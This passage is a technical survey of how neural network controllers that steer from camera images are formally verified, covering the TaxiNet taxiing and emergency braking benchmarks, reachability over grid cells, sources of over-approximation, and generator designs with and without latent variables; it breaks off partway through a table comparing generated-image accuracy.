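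As in Boeing's TaxiNet, which Fremont and colleagues tested, the network only estimates the aircraft's position and heading, and a handwritten rule does the steering. In the taxiing study, the rule is

φ = −0.74 p̂ − 0.44 θ̂

where p̂ and θ̂ are the network's estimates and all angles are in degrees. If the network estimates that the aircraft is 5 m to the positive side of the line and parallel to it, the rule gives −3.7°, which steers back towards the line. The rule is linear, so it can become part of the network's last layer.

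Katz and colleagues first trained a convolutional GAN, a type that generally produces good images, but its layers were too large and complicated for the verifier. They then *distilled* it by training a smaller network to imitate it. The smaller network receives the same state and latent values as the GAN, and training reduces the difference between the two output images. Katz's thesis defence slides, *Safe Machine Learning-Based Perception via Closed-Loop Analysis* (2023), compare images from this network with images from a network of the same kind trained directly against a discriminator.

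The distilled generator uses only fully connected layers and ReLUs. Cai and colleagues list eight layers for the joined network, with up to 256 neurons per layer in the generator and as few as eight per layer in the controller.

Distillation can't make the proof invalid, because the proof is about the smaller network, not the GAN. If the smaller network copies the GAN poorly, the proof is still correct, but it covers different images from those the GAN would have produced. The important match is between the smaller network's images and the camera's. The team proposed a recall metric to measure this separately.

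### Bounding the steering angle in each cell

The state space runs from −11 to 11 m and from −30° to 30°. A 128 by 128 grid divides it into cells that are 22/128 ≈ 0.17 m wide and 60/128 ≈ 0.47° high, while the latent box is not divided. For each cell, a tool has to find the smallest and largest steering angles that the joined network can output for any state in the cell and any latent values in the box. This gives two optimisation problems per cell, or 32,768 in total.

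Strong, Katz and colleagues (2021), in *ZoPE*, built a solver for problems of this kind, in which a ReLU network has few inputs. It tracks possible values with *zonotopes*. A zonotope expresses each neuron's value as a centre plus multiples of shared variables that each range from −1 to 1. Take the two-neuron steering example, with x between 4 and 6 and y between 1 and 5. Writing x = 5 + a and y = 3 + 2b gives

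- first neuron: 2x + 3y = 19 + 2a + 6b
- second neuron: x + y = 8 + a + 2b
- output: 11 + a + 4b

The output lies between 11 − 5 = 6 and 11 + 5 = 16, which is the exact range. When the solver has to enclose the bend in a ReLU, it adds another variable for the error.

The solver combines this with branch and bound. The zonotope gives an upper bound on the steering angle, and running the network on the centre of the input region gives an angle the network actually produces. The solver keeps halving regions along their longest side until the gap between the two angles is small enough. On a batch of optimisation problems from the taxiing study, Strong and colleagues found the solver 85 times as fast as a method based on mixed-integer programming.

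### One cell, worked through

The dynamics use a taxi speed v of 5 m/s and a distance L of 5 m between the front and rear wheels. As Cai and colleagues specify, the controller gives one command per second, and the simulation updates the state every Δt = 0.05 s:

p ← p + vΔt sin θ

θ ← θ + (v/L)Δt tan φ

Each steering angle therefore stays in force for 20 updates.

Consider the cell with p between 4.98 and 5.16 m and θ between 0° and 0.47°. If the network always estimated the state perfectly, the steering rule would give between −4.02° and −3.69°. The real interval is wider because the images vary with the latent variables and the network misreads some of them. Suppose the verifier returns −5° to −3°. (This interval is made up, but everything else in the calculation comes from the benchmark.)

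At a steering angle of −5°, each update changes the heading by 0.05 × tan(−5°) radians, or about −0.25°, which adds up to −5.01° in one second. At −3°, the total is −3.00°. Within these ranges, sin and tan increase steadily, so two runs bound all the others, one with the lowest position, heading and steering angle and one with the highest.

| | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Position at the start | 4.98 m | 5.16 m |
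| Heading error at the start | 0° | 0.47° |
| Steering angle | −5° | −3° |
| Heading error after 1 s | −5.01° | −2.53° |
| Position after 1 s | 4.78 m | 5.07 m |

The resulting rectangle touches three cells in position and six in heading, so the original cell has 18 possible successors. The assumed interval seems realistic, since Cai and colleagues also found 18 successors when they applied the original method to an example cell.

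The rectangle is an over-approximation because it pairs every state in the cell with every steering angle in the interval, even though some angles may be possible only in one corner of the cell. Rounding up to whole cells enlarges it further. Both steps keep the proof valid because they can only add successors.

### Marking the unsafe cells

Once every cell has a list of successors, the verifier no longer needs the networks, and the remaining calculation uses only a table of 16,384 cells. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) introduced this calculation for aircraft collision avoidance, where the dynamics are partly random. It gives an upper bound on the probability of reaching an unsafe state from each cell by assuming the worst command possible in that cell and the worst cell each random outcome could lead to.

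The taxiing dynamics have no random part, so each value is either 0 or 1:

- F(c) = 1 if cell c contains a state with |p| > 10
- otherwise, F(c) = the largest F(c′) among the successors c′ of c

The calculation starts with a 1 in every cell beyond the edge of the runway and a 0 in all the others. It then changes a cell to 1 if at least one of its successors is 1, and repeats this until nothing changes. Each round builds on the values from the previous one, which makes this an example of *dynamic programming*. The calculation has to stop because there are finitely many cells and a 1 never changes back to 0. The worked cell stays at 0 only if all 18 of its successors do.

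A cell that still has a 0 at the end has no marked successors. After one second, an aircraft that started there must be in another cell with a 0, and the same is true after every later second. This is why the proof has no time limit, even though the tool analysed only one second of motion per cell. (A successor outside the grid has to count as unsafe, or the argument would fail.)

A 1 may come from a successor that only the over-approximation added, so by itself it leaves a cell unresolved, not falsified.

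### Which starting states are safe?

The proof succeeded for most of the runway. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) repeated the analysis with different tools and reports that the aircraft can start at any distance from the centreline within the runway, as long as its heading error is small enough. Its version verified 90% of the cells at one command per second. The unresolved states on the runway are mainly those near an edge with the nose pointing outwards. Katz's slides label them "potentially unsafe".

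Many of these states are actually unsafe. For example, if an aircraft starts 9.8 m from the centreline and points 20° away from it, the steering rule gives only about −16°, even with perfect estimates. One second later, the aircraft is 10.85 m from the line and off the runway. A better verifier or generator could not prove this start safe; that would require a different steering rule or a lower speed.

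### Does the aircraft reach the centre?

The second property, P2, requires the controller to bring the aircraft close to the centreline. To check this, the tool works forwards from all cells that overlap the region from −10 to 10 m and from −10° to 10°, which is about 30% of the grid. It collects all their successors, then the successors of those, and so on, one round for each second of taxiing.

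If a round produces the same set as the round before, so will every later round, and the aircraft will stay within that set from then on. Katz and colleagues found that the set shrank towards the middle of the runway and stopped changing after 16 seconds.

This time is consistent with the steering rule. With perfect estimates, an aircraft that starts 10 m from the line and parallel to it would be about 5.6 m away after five seconds, 1.7 m after ten and 0.2 m after 16. The starting position hardly matters by then, so most of what remains in the set must come from variation in the generated images, errors in the network's estimates and the rounding to cells.

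The set converges in every version, but the exact time depends on details of the analysis. It is 20 seconds in a figure from the journal version that ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues reproduce, 20 in their own version, and 22 in Cai and colleagues'. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues attribute the small differences between their sets and the original ones to how they treated the physics and bounded the network's output. When Cai and colleagues repeated the original method, the final set had 661 cells, about 4% of the grid, though later methods have made it much smaller.

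P2 does not imply P1. The starting region for P2 includes an aircraft at 10 m that points 10° outwards. With perfect estimates, this aircraft would go about 0.4 m beyond the edge, then turn back and reach the centre. An engineer who wants both properties has to restrict the starting states to those that P1 covers.

### Runs on true and generated images

Both proofs are about the surrogate system. To compare it with the original system, Katz and colleagues simulated taxiing runs with images from X-Plane and with images from the generator. The controller steered the aircraft towards the centreline with both sets of images.

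This is encouraging but weak evidence that the images themselves match. The loop corrects many small errors, so two different sets of images can lead to similar paths. A few runs also try only a few sequences of latent values, whereas the proof covers all of them.

Julian and colleagues ran a larger test with true images, but it used an earlier steering rule that controlled the rudder. They simulated 400 runs under four cloud conditions and at random times between 9 am and 3 pm. The aircraft started up to 5 m from the centreline with a heading error of up to 20°. After 20 seconds, its distance from the centreline averaged 0.287 m and never exceeded 1.015 m, and its heading error was always below 2°.

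These final states fit in a rectangle of about 2 m by 4°. The 661 cells in Cai and colleagues' final set cover more than six times that area. The comparison is rough because the steering rules and aircraft models differ. Some of the excess probably comes from over-approximation, but some may come from latent values whose images cause larger controller errors than any X-Plane image in those 400 runs.

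## Why do the computed reachable sets grow too large, and what shrinks them?

In the taxiing proof, the computed set stops shrinking at 661 cells around the centreline, a much larger area than where simulated runs end. Cai and colleagues trace the excess to two errors. *One-step error* arises within a control period, when the analysis loses the link between the state and the command. *Multi-step error* arises from rounding the result up to whole cells after every period. Either error can make a proof fail even when the system is safe.

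### Both errors in a small example

Suppose a vehicle is x metres from a line, and once a second its controller moves it 30% of the way back. The command is u = −0.3x, so the next position is x + u = 0.7x. The cells are 1 m wide, and the vehicle starts between 5 and 6 m from the line.

The original method first bounds the command between −1.8 and −1.5. It then adds the lowest command to the lowest position and the highest command to the highest position, which gives 3.2 to 4.5 m. The true range is 3.5 to 4.2 m, so the computed range is nearly twice as wide as it should be after one step. Its lower end is too low because the method pairs the position 5 m with the command −1.8, which the controller gives only at 6 m.

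Rounding to whole cells also enlarges the set. Even the true range of 3.5 to 4.2 m overlaps two cells, so the next calculation must start from the full range of 3 to 5 m. The table compares three ways of continuing.

| Method | After 1 s | Cells | After 2 s | Cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate bounds on state and command | 3.2 to 4.5 m | 3 to 5 m | 1.8 to 3.8 m | 1 to 4 m |
| Link kept, rounding every second | 3.5 to 4.2 m | 3 to 5 m | 2.1 to 3.5 m | 2 to 4 m |
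| Link kept, rounding every two seconds | 3.5 to 4.2 m | no rounding | 2.45 to 2.94 m | 2 to 3 m |

The errors also limit how far a set can shrink. The real vehicle keeps getting closer to the line, but if the calculation continues, the three sets stop shrinking at five, three and one cells. For example, with the link kept and rounding every second, a vehicle between 2 and 3 m from the line moves to between 1.4 and 2.1 m. That range still overlaps the vehicle's original cell, so the cell never leaves the set.

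A controller that returned the same vehicle 60% of the way each second would move it to between 0.8 and 1.2 m, outside the old cell. Cai and colleagues point out that fast convergence can compensate for over-approximation in this way. The success of a proof may therefore depend as much on how fast the controller converges as on how precise the verifier is. Smaller cells would help too, but halving both sides of every cell in the taxiing grid would quadruple the number of cells to analyse.

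### Composition, and the trouble with the tangent

Cai and colleagues reduce one-step error by *composition*, joining the dynamics to the generator and controller before computing bounds. The verifier then bounds the next state directly as a function of the current one. In the example, it would bound 0.7x instead of bounding x and −0.3x separately.

The simplest way to do this is to add the dynamics to the joined network as one more layer, but this failed for taxiing. The heading changes with the tangent of the steering angle. α,β-CROWN can handle tangents, but it starts from rough bounds and refines them later. Its first bounds on the steering angle went past 90°, where the tangent grows without limit, even though the steering rule with perfect estimates never gives more than about 21° anywhere on the grid. The bound on the new heading became infinite, and the verification failed in the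 first round of refinement.

Cai and colleagues therefore used another verifier, nnenum, which computes the exact outputs of a ReLU network as a collection of *star sets*. Like a zonotope, a star set expresses every value through shared variables, but it also includes linear inequalities that those variables must satisfy. When the input to a ReLU could be positive or negative, nnenum can split the set into one part for each sign and add an inequality to each part, without losing precision. The state and the steering angle share the same variables, so the split also preserves the link between them.

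The tangent still needs an approximation, but now only over angles that the network can produce. The method replaces the curve with a straight line through the centre of the set and adds a bound on the difference. For steering angles between −5° and −3°, this bound adds at most about 0.0015° to the heading over one second, compared with a cell height of 0.47°. However, exact analysis works only for ReLU networks of moderate size.

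### Unrolling several steps

Composition does not reduce the rounding between periods, so Cai and colleagues *unroll* the loop to round less often. They chain several copies of the generator, controller and dynamics and treat the chain as one large network. Each copy has its own latent variables, so the two-step taxiing network has six inputs, two for the state and four for the latent values. The tool rounds only the result at the end of the chain, but it must also compute the sets at the intermediate steps so that the proof covers them.

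The taxiing results follow the same pattern as the small example. The table's second column gives the number of cells the aircraft might be in two seconds after starting from one example cell.

| Method | Cells after 2 s | Cells at convergence | Time to converge | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 55 | 661 | 22 s | – |
| Composition, one step | 40 | 383 | 22 s | 51 hours |
| Composition, two steps | 25 | 240 | 26 s | 3,955 hours |

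The original method's final set is 175% larger than the two-step set, so composition and unrolling together removed 64% of the original cells. The remaining 240 cells cover about 2.4 times the area of the rectangle that contained all the final states in Julian and colleagues' 400 simulated runs. The original set covered more than six times that area. Over-approximation therefore explains much of the gap between the original set and the simulations, though the comparison is rough.

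The two-step set probably takes longer to converge because it has further to shrink. The calculation ends only when two successive sets are identical, so slightly looser bounds could keep a few cells at the edge changing for longer. This may be why the rerun of the original method took 22 seconds, rather than the 20 seconds in the figure that ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues reproduce from the journal version.

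Unrolling a second step multiplied the computing time by 77, to the equivalent of about 165 days on one machine. Cai and colleagues did not try a third step for taxiing. These figures are rough because they combine times from machines with different hardware.

### The emergency braking benchmark

Cai and colleagues also introduced a harder test, in which a car must brake to avoid hitting a stopped vehicle. The state is the distance d, from 0 to 60 m, and the speed v, from 0 to 30 m/s. A 100 by 100 grid divides the state space into 10,000 cells of 0.6 m by 0.3 m/s. A perception network estimates the distance from a 32 by 32 pixel image, and a second network turns this estimate and the true speed into a braking command u between 0 and 1. The images come from the CARLA simulator, in a greyscale and a colour version. In the proof, a generator produces the images from the distance and four latent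 variables, each limited to the narrow range from −0.01 to 0.01.

The controller gives a command every 0.05 seconds, or at 20 Hz. With the constants that Akinwande and colleagues read from the released model, one period changes the state as follows:

d ← d − 0.05v

v ← v − 0.05(2.53 + 5.40u)

The car slows by 2.53 m/s² without braking and by 7.93 m/s² at full braking, so stopping from speed v takes roughly v²/5.06 or v²/15.86 metres, respectively. At these rates, about 3,800 cells are safe even if the controller never brakes, and about 3,300 contain a starting state from which no controller could avoid a collision. The outcome depends on the networks only in the remaining 2,900 or so.

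The networks in this benchmark are too large for exact analysis and contain functions other than ReLUs. But the dynamics are linear, so Cai and colleagues could add them as an extra network layer and use α,β-CROWN. To find the successors of a cell, they ran simulations to see which cells were reached, then widened that range until α,β-CROWN could prove it contained every possible outcome.

They first ran 5,000 simulations from each cell of the greyscale version and found collisions from 3,463 cells. They then tried to prove the others safe:

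| Steps unrolled | Cells verified |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 384 |
| 3 | 2,669 |

Even the three-step method left 3,868 cells unresolved, and it verified fewer cells than elementary mechanics shows to be safe without any braking.

### How rounding can undo braking

The one-step method failed even for the cell with the greatest distance (59.4 to 60 m) and the lowest speed (0 to 0.3 m/s). Without braking, a car in this cell stops within three periods and travels less than 3 cm, but the analysis allows it to travel the full 60 m.

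A car that starts 59.4 m from the obstacle at 0.3 m/s is 59.385 m away after one period and has slowed to 0.17 m/s. Its position now falls in the neighbouring cell. The analysis rounds up to that whole cell, which includes distances as short as 58.8 m and speeds as high as 0.3 m/s. The same thing happens each period, so after about 100 periods the computed set includes a car that reaches the obstacle still moving at 0.3 m/s.

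The two-step method proved this cell safe because, over two periods, the car can come to rest before rounding restores its speed. Stopping from 0.3 m/s within one period would take 64% of full braking, but stopping within two takes only about 9%.

Unrolling more than three steps took too long to be practical, so Cai and colleagues lengthened the control period instead. In principle, a controller that reacts less often should do worse, and simulations did find collisions from slightly more cells, 3,521 at 10 Hz and 3,617 at 5 Hz. But the number of verified cells rose sharply:

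| Control frequency | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | Unresolved after 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Hz | 0 | 384 | 2,669 | 3,868 |
| 10 Hz | 390 | 2,892 | 5,739 | 740 |
| 5 Hz | 2,859 | 5,883 | 6,035 | 348 |

The time between roundings seems to matter far more than the frequency. Rounding every 0.1 seconds gave 384 verified cells at 20 Hz and 390 at 10 Hz. Rounding every 0.2 seconds gave 2,892 at 10 Hz and 2,859 at 5 Hz. At 5 Hz, the car loses at least 0.5 m/s in every period, more than the height of a cell, so rounding can't cancel all of the slowing.

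A proof for a 5 Hz controller does not apply to a 20 Hz controller on the same car, because the two react at different moments and to different images. An engineer could choose the slower controller because it is easier to verify, but at 30 m/s the car would travel 6 m between images.

ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues found a similar effect in taxiing. Their fixed-frequency analysis verified 90% of cells at one command per second, 76% at ten, and none at 100. They then modelled a controller that steers continuously. For each cell, they approximated the steering command with a linear formula and an error margin, as in the LinearizeNN benchmark. A reachability tool for continuous motion could use this formula without stepping through individual commands, and it verified 84% of the cells.

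This result depends on the margins being wide enough. α,β-CROWN and nnenum could not determine whether they were for about 80% of the cells, even after the team raised α,β-CROWN's time limit to 12 hours. Most of the queries that finished showed that the margins were wide enough, but in a few cells the network exceeded the margin by about 5%. Widening the margins by a further 10% lowered the verified share only to 83%, but most of the continuous-time result still lacks a complete proof.

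### Combining forward and backward analysis

Akinwande and colleagues resolved all 10,000 cells of the greyscale braking benchmark at the original 20 Hz with the original generator. They first searched each cell for a collision, since finding one settles the cell with the least computation. They simulated 5,000 random combinations of starting state and latent values from the cell, then repeated any collision in higher-precision arithmetic. One confirmed collision falsifies the whole cell, even though other starting states in it may be safe.

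For each remaining cell, *forward analysis* computes bounds on the car's distance and speed, one period at a time. It computes each period's bounds from the previous period's bounds rather than from whole grid cells, which avoids the rounding that restored the car's speed in the example above. The cell is safe if the upper bound on speed reaches zero before the lower bound on distance does. The analysis covers up to 238 periods, just long enough for a car at 30 m/s to stop without braking.

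If the bounds are too loose, the procedure tightens them by adjusting the slopes of the straight lines that enclose each ReLU. It can also cut the cell into smaller pieces, usually up to 6 by 6, and must then verify every piece. Another option is to split by the controller's action, as in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*. The procedure then uses *symbolic analysis*, which unrolls several steps and bounds them together, as Cai and colleagues did.

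The last resort is *backward analysis*, which starts from the collision and computes which states could lead to it in the time left. Suppose the forward bounds show that after some periods the car is at least 5 m from the obstacle and moving at no more than 3 m/s. Forward analysis might need another 24 periods to bring the car to rest, and its bounds could widen in each one. But a car at 3 m/s stops in less than 2 m even without braking, so no state within those bounds can lead to a collision, which completes the proof. The actual procedure can also use bounds on the networks, so it works even where the car has to brake.

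The table shows which analysis settled each cell. The colour results come from a different generator and perception network.

| Analysis | Greyscale cells | Colour cells |
|---|---|---|
| Falsification | 3,464 | 3,498 |
| Forward analysis | 2,208 | 305 |
| Tighter bounds and splitting | 551 | 156 |
| Symbolic analysis | 3 | 0 |
| Backward analysis | 3,774 | 4,216 |
| Unresolved | 0 | 1,825 |

Backward analysis settled more than half of the 6,536 verified greyscale cells, including all 2,669 that Cai and colleagues had verified. It starts from the forward bounds, so these results also depend on forward analysis. Only about 3,800 cells are safe without braking, so some 2,700 of the proofs must depend on what the networks do.

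Symbolic analysis settled only three cells, which is surprising because unrolling had produced all of Cai and colleagues' verified cells at 20 Hz. Akinwande and colleagues have not yet determined why. Unrolling may have helped mainly by reducing the rounding to grid cells, and the new procedure no longer rounds after every step.

The greyscale benchmark took 1,043 GPU-hours (hours of computing on one graphics processor, here an Nvidia H100). The 2,669 cells that Cai and colleagues had verified took less than 10 of these hours. The procedure resolved more than 80% of all cells in 160 hours, and the remaining cells took about 880. Cai and colleagues' three-step analysis took 374 GPU-hours on hardware they do not specify in detail.

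Rounding error is the one numerical weakness in the proofs. The graphics processor computes the bounds with limited precision, and Akinwande and colleagues do not claim that the bounds remain valid under every possible rounding error. They check the final signs in higher precision and record discrepancies with the original results, but a bound that clears zero by only a small margin still deserves some caution.

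### Colour images and attention layers

The original colour benchmark uses *attention layers* in both the generator and the perception network. These layers combine information from different parts of an image using weights that they compute from the image. An ordinary layer multiplies uncertain values by fixed weights, which is easy to bound. In an attention layer the weights are uncertain too, so a verifier has to bound products of uncertain quantities, and these bounds can quickly become loose.

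Cai and colleagues analysed this version at 10 Hz but reported no colour results at 20 Hz. Their three-step method verified 5,707 cells and left 776 unresolved, almost the same as for the greyscale version at 10 Hz, but it took 3,609 GPU-hours. When Akinwande and colleagues tried the original colour generator, the verification problem did not fit in an H100's memory.

Akinwande and colleagues therefore replaced the generator with a much smaller one of their own, whose only latent variable is the height of the sun, and replaced the perception network with a convolutional one. In 550 GPU-hours, the procedure resolved 8,175 of the 10,000 cells at 20 Hz. It had failed on three of the other 1,825 and had not yet analysed the rest. They estimate that the full benchmark would take about 3,600 GPU-hours if the last cells are as difficult as in the greyscale version. These proofs are for a different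 surrogate system from the one in the original colour benchmark, which remains unsolved at 20 Hz.

One experiment tested how much attention hinders verification. It kept the new generator and gave each of three perception networks about 10 GPU-hours. All three started with the same block of 100 cells, covering distances from 10.8 to 16.8 m and speeds from 8.7 to 11.7 m/s, where the car nearly always has to brake to stop in time.

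| Perception network | Parameters | Cells verified | Mean distance error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 98,000 | 120 | 0.384 m |
| Small attention network | 112,000 | 55 | 0.383 m |
| Attention network of the original size | 1.73 million | 10 | 0.166 m |

Verification of the convolutional network finished the block and continued to other cells, averaging about five minutes per cell. The small attention network was equally accurate but took about 11 minutes per cell, and the large one took nearly an hour. The large network would probably serve a driver best, since its distance estimates were more than twice as accurate as the others', but it was also by far the hardest to verify in this test.

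## What should the generator take as input besides the state?

The small colour generator that Akinwande and colleagues built for the braking benchmark has one latent variable, the height of the sun. Earlier generators have several, which are random numbers with no assigned meaning, and another recent design has none. The choice of latent variables determines which images a proof covers and how tight its bounds can be. Researchers disagree about it because a smaller set of images gives tighter bounds but may omit images that a real camera takes.

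### Latent variables without a meaning

A conditional GAN learns to use its random latent variables to represent whatever differs between images taken in the same state, so engineers don't have to list or measure the causes of variation. If the training images include clouds, worn paint and different stretches of runway, the latent variables can in principle account for all of these.

A verifier needs a range for each variable, but a variable without a physical meaning has no natural limits, as Geng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Deterministic World Models for Verification of Closed-loop Vision-based Systems*. The taxiing proof used −0.8 to 0.8, and the braking benchmark of Cai and colleagues uses −0.01 to 0.01. Neither range translates into a condition such as "between 9 am and 3 pm", so a pilot could not tell by looking out of the window whether the proof applies. Wide ranges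 also make reachable sets grow, which gives engineers a reason to choose narrow ranges.

Geng and colleagues also argue that GANs are at odds with proofs, because GAN training uses noise to produce variety, while a proof requires the images that belong to a particular state. In their example, an image of a swinging pendulum, they let the angle vary only from 0.81 to 0.82 radians and two latent variables from −0.1 to 0.1. The resulting pixel bounds allowed the pendulum to appear where there should have been background, and added noise to the rest of the image. A generator without latent variables gave much narrower bounds.

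### A generator that takes only the state

Their *deterministic world model* is a decoder g that maps each state s to a single image, Î = g(s). The verifier has no latent box to bound, only the cell of states. The team trains the decoder on pairs of states and true images I, using the loss

L = (1/HW) Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ(Îᵢⱼ − Iᵢⱼ)² + λ‖C(Î) − C(I)‖²

where H and W are the height and width of the image, C is the controller, and λ sets the weight of the second term.

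The first term penalises differences between pixels, with weights w that make some pixels count more than others. For example, suppose a white image of 96 by 96 pixels contains a black pole 2 pixels wide and 30 tall. If the decoder draws the pole one pixel too far to the right, 60 pixels are wrong, and the unweighted error is 60/9,216 ≈ 0.0065. A faint grey error of 0.08 in every pixel scores almost the same, although it probably affects a controller balancing the pole much less. With a weight of 10 on the pixels that are dark in the true image, the error for the shifted pole is about five times the error for the grey.

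The study's original version used a brightness threshold of this kind because the important objects in its images were darker than the background. A 2026 revision weights pixels by saliency, which usually means how strongly a pixel influences a network's output.

The second term, the *control-consistency loss*, compares the controller's commands for the true and the generated image. It penalises even a tiny visual error if that error changes the command. However, it fits the generator to one particular controller, so after retraining the controller, engineers would have to check the generator again and perhaps retrain it too.

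### Four benchmarks with little to vary

Three of the four benchmarks are standard control exercises: balancing a pole on a moving cart (CartPole), driving an underpowered car up a hill (MountainCar) and controlling a pendulum. The fourth is a version of emergency braking. All use greyscale images of 96 by 96 pixels.

The comparison uses a *robustness* score, which measures how far a run is from violating its requirement. In the braking task, the car must stop within 3.5 m of the vehicle ahead without hitting it. The score is the smaller of two numbers: the shortest distance reached, and 3.5 m minus the final distance. A car that stops 1 m behind the other vehicle scores 1. For each set of starting states, the verifier computes an interval that contains the scores of all runs. The requirement holds if the whole interval is above zero, and the result is unresolved if the interval contains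 zero.

The table below compares the deterministic model with a conditional GAN, with ranges across the four benchmarks. For the last two rows, both generators had the same starting states and verifier.

| Measure | Deterministic model |
|---|---|
| Squared image error | 3.2 to 16.6 times lower |
| Error in the controller's action | 1.6 to 16.9 times lower |
| Deviation from runs with true images | 1.2 to 50 times lower |
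| Robustness interval | 1.9 to 69 times narrower |
| Reachable states over the whole run | 2.0 to 637 times smaller |

The original version of the study also checked how many safe cells each generator allowed the verifier to prove. Geng and colleagues treated a cell as safe if 100 simulated runs from it, with true images, all reached the goal. With the deterministic model, the verifier proved 85% of these cells in CartPole and 93% in Pendulum. With the GAN, it proved 76% in both. (For MountainCar, the GAN's published scores seem to contradict the accompanying text, so they are hard to use.)

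These are large differences, but the test favours a generator without latent variables. The original study defines the camera as a function that produces exactly one image for each state. This is reasonable for CartPole, MountainCar and Pendulum, whose simulators always draw the same image for a given state. Any variation that a GAN adds to that image is an error, and the latent box makes the verifier include it in the proof. The results therefore show that latent variables are a disadvantage when each state has only one correct image.

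The GAN and the decoder are also trained differently. The GAN learns to produce images that a discriminator classifies as real, whereas the decoder learns to reproduce a particular image for each state. The decoder's lower image error could come from its training method as well as from the missing latent variables. The control-consistency loss seems to contribute less. In CartPole, a statistical bound on how far runs with generated images differ from runs with true images fell from 1.472 with the GAN to 0.111 with a decoder trained without this loss, and to 0.093 with it.

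### Splitting along the dimension that changes the actions

Even without latent variables, the images remain the main source of loose bounds. Geng and colleagues separated the over-approximation caused by the decoder and controller from that caused by the dynamics. The two networks accounted for an average of 67% to 78% of the total, depending on the benchmark. Their share was smallest for small sets of starting states, across which the images barely change.

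The usual remedy is to split the set of starting states into smaller cells. Halving a four-dimensional cell along every dimension creates 16 pieces. Halving it along one dimension creates only two, but the choice of dimension then matters a great deal.

*Action-guided splitting* uses simulated runs to estimate how much each state variable makes the controller's actions diverge, then halves the cell along the variable with the largest effect. CartPole shows why later actions matter. Its state consists of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. A single image does not show the cart's velocity, so the velocity does not affect the current action. But it determines where the cart will appear in the next images, so it affects later actions. Action-guided splitting split cells along the cart's velocity in 34% of its splits, compared with 6% for a rule based on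 the robustness score, which hardly depends on that velocity.

Each rule in the table had 800 seconds to settle as many starting states as possible.

| Where to halve a cell | CartPole, unresolved | Braking, unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| Along every side | 21.9% | 80.6% |
| Along the widest side | 17.9% | 76.4% |
| Along the variable that most affects the robustness score | 63.4% | 61.0% |
| Along the variable that most affects the current action | 86.1% | 83.3% |
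| Action-guided | 8.2% | 55.6% |

Action-guided splitting was the only method to resolve 90% of the CartPole states in the time allowed, taking 556 seconds. On MountainCar and Pendulum, which have two state variables, it did about as well as the best alternative. Even the best method left more than half of the braking states unresolved.

Besides distance and speed, the braking test's state includes brake strength, which represents brake wear, and the car's deceleration without braking, which represents road friction. Both are uncertain, so each has a range of possible values, but it stays constant during a run. Neither is visible to the camera, so the decoder still receives only the distance and speed.

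### Latent variables tied to physical quantities

Before the deterministic model appeared, Geng co-authored *Four Principles for Physically Interpretable World Models* with Peper, Mao and colleagues (2025), in which they argued that a generator's internal variables should correspond to physical quantities. The disagreement is thus about whether to replace unnamed noise, which both groups reject for proofs. Geng and colleagues delete it, while Akinwande and colleagues replace it with quantities such as the height of the sun.

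Akinwande and colleagues object that a deterministic model produces one image per state and so leaves out the environmental variation that makes the problem hard. In their *stochastic world model*, the state determines the geometry of the scene and the latent variables change its appearance. The state first passes through layers that build up a set of *feature maps*, grids of numbers that each represent some visual pattern. The latent variables z then scale and shift each map h:

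h′ = (1 + γ(z))h + β(z)

Here γ and β are linear functions of z plus a constant, with separate values for each map. The generator applies this step to its last set of feature maps and again to the image just before the final layer. Training starts with γ and β at zero, so the generator begins as a state-only decoder and then learns what the latent variables should change.

Existing tools can easily bound most of the other layers. One example is batch normalisation, which becomes a fixed scaling and shift after training. The team chose it over layer normalisation, which divides by a quantity that depends on the input. The difficult operation is the product of γ(z) and h, because both factors are uncertain, as in an attention layer, but the generator needs this product in only two places.

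The verifier encloses the product with a *McCormick relaxation*, a set of four linear bounds. Suppose the scale m = 1 + γ(z) lies between 0.8 and 1.2 and the feature h between 2 and 3. Then m − 0.8 and h − 2 are both nonnegative, so (m − 0.8)(h − 2) ≥ 0, and expanding this gives the first bound below. The others follow in the same way.

- mh ≥ 0.8h + 2m − 1.6
- mh ≥ 1.2h + 3m − 3.6
- mh ≤ 1.2h + 2m − 2.4
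- mh ≤ 0.8h + 3m − 2.4

At m = 1 and h = 2.5, the true product is 2.5, and the bounds give 2.4 to 2.6. This is the largest error in the range. Halving the range of m halves the error, so a verifier can tighten the bounds by splitting the sun's height into smaller intervals.

To collect training images for the colour version, the team ran the braking controller in the CARLA simulator, using the true distance instead of a camera estimate. They recorded 13,056 images from 240 runs in one simulated town and chose a fixed sun height between 0° and 90° for each run. The generator learns to reproduce each image from the recorded distance, speed and sun height. Training does not use the controller's commands, so the generator, unlike the deterministic model, is not fitted to a particular controller.

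The proof allows the sun's height to change at every step, even from the horizon to directly overhead in 0.05 seconds, which is less realistic than the training data. An engineer could exclude such jumps by adding the sun's height to the state and holding it constant, as Geng and colleagues do with brake strength. Dividing the height into ten intervals of 9° would multiply the number of cells by ten, but each cell would cover a much smaller range of images.

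Scaling and shifting also limit what a latent variable can change. With the state fixed, a higher sun can make a pattern stronger or weaker, but it can't move the pattern across the image. A shadow that should slide along the road would instead tend to fade out in one place and fade in at another. For sun heights in between, the generator could produce two faint shadows where a camera would record a single dark one. This could matter for taxiing, since Fremont and colleagues found that the aircraft's own moving shadow was one of the causes of TaxiNet's failures.

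Physical latent variables need measurements as well. A simulator provides the sun's height with every image, and for a real camera it can be calculated from the time and place, but nobody routinely records how wet the road is or how worn its markings are. *Physically Interpretable World Models via Weakly Supervised Representation Learning* (2024) describes a possible solution, which aligns a model's internal variables with physical quantities by using information about their distributions instead of an exact label for each image. The method was tested on recovering the state and dynamics of CartPole, a simulated lunar lander and a small self-driving car, so whether it would help with weather or road surfaces is still unknown.

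### How closely do the generated images match?

Akinwande and colleagues tested both their generators and the GANs from the earlier benchmarks on images held out of their own training data. The table gives root mean square error (RMSE), on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and structural similarity (SSIM), which compares local patterns of brightness and contrast. An SSIM of 1 means two images are identical.

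| Task | Generator | Parameters | RMSE | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing | Original GAN | 2.76 million | 0.0414 | 0.855 |
| Taxiing | Distilled GAN | 232,000 | 0.0407 | 0.849 |
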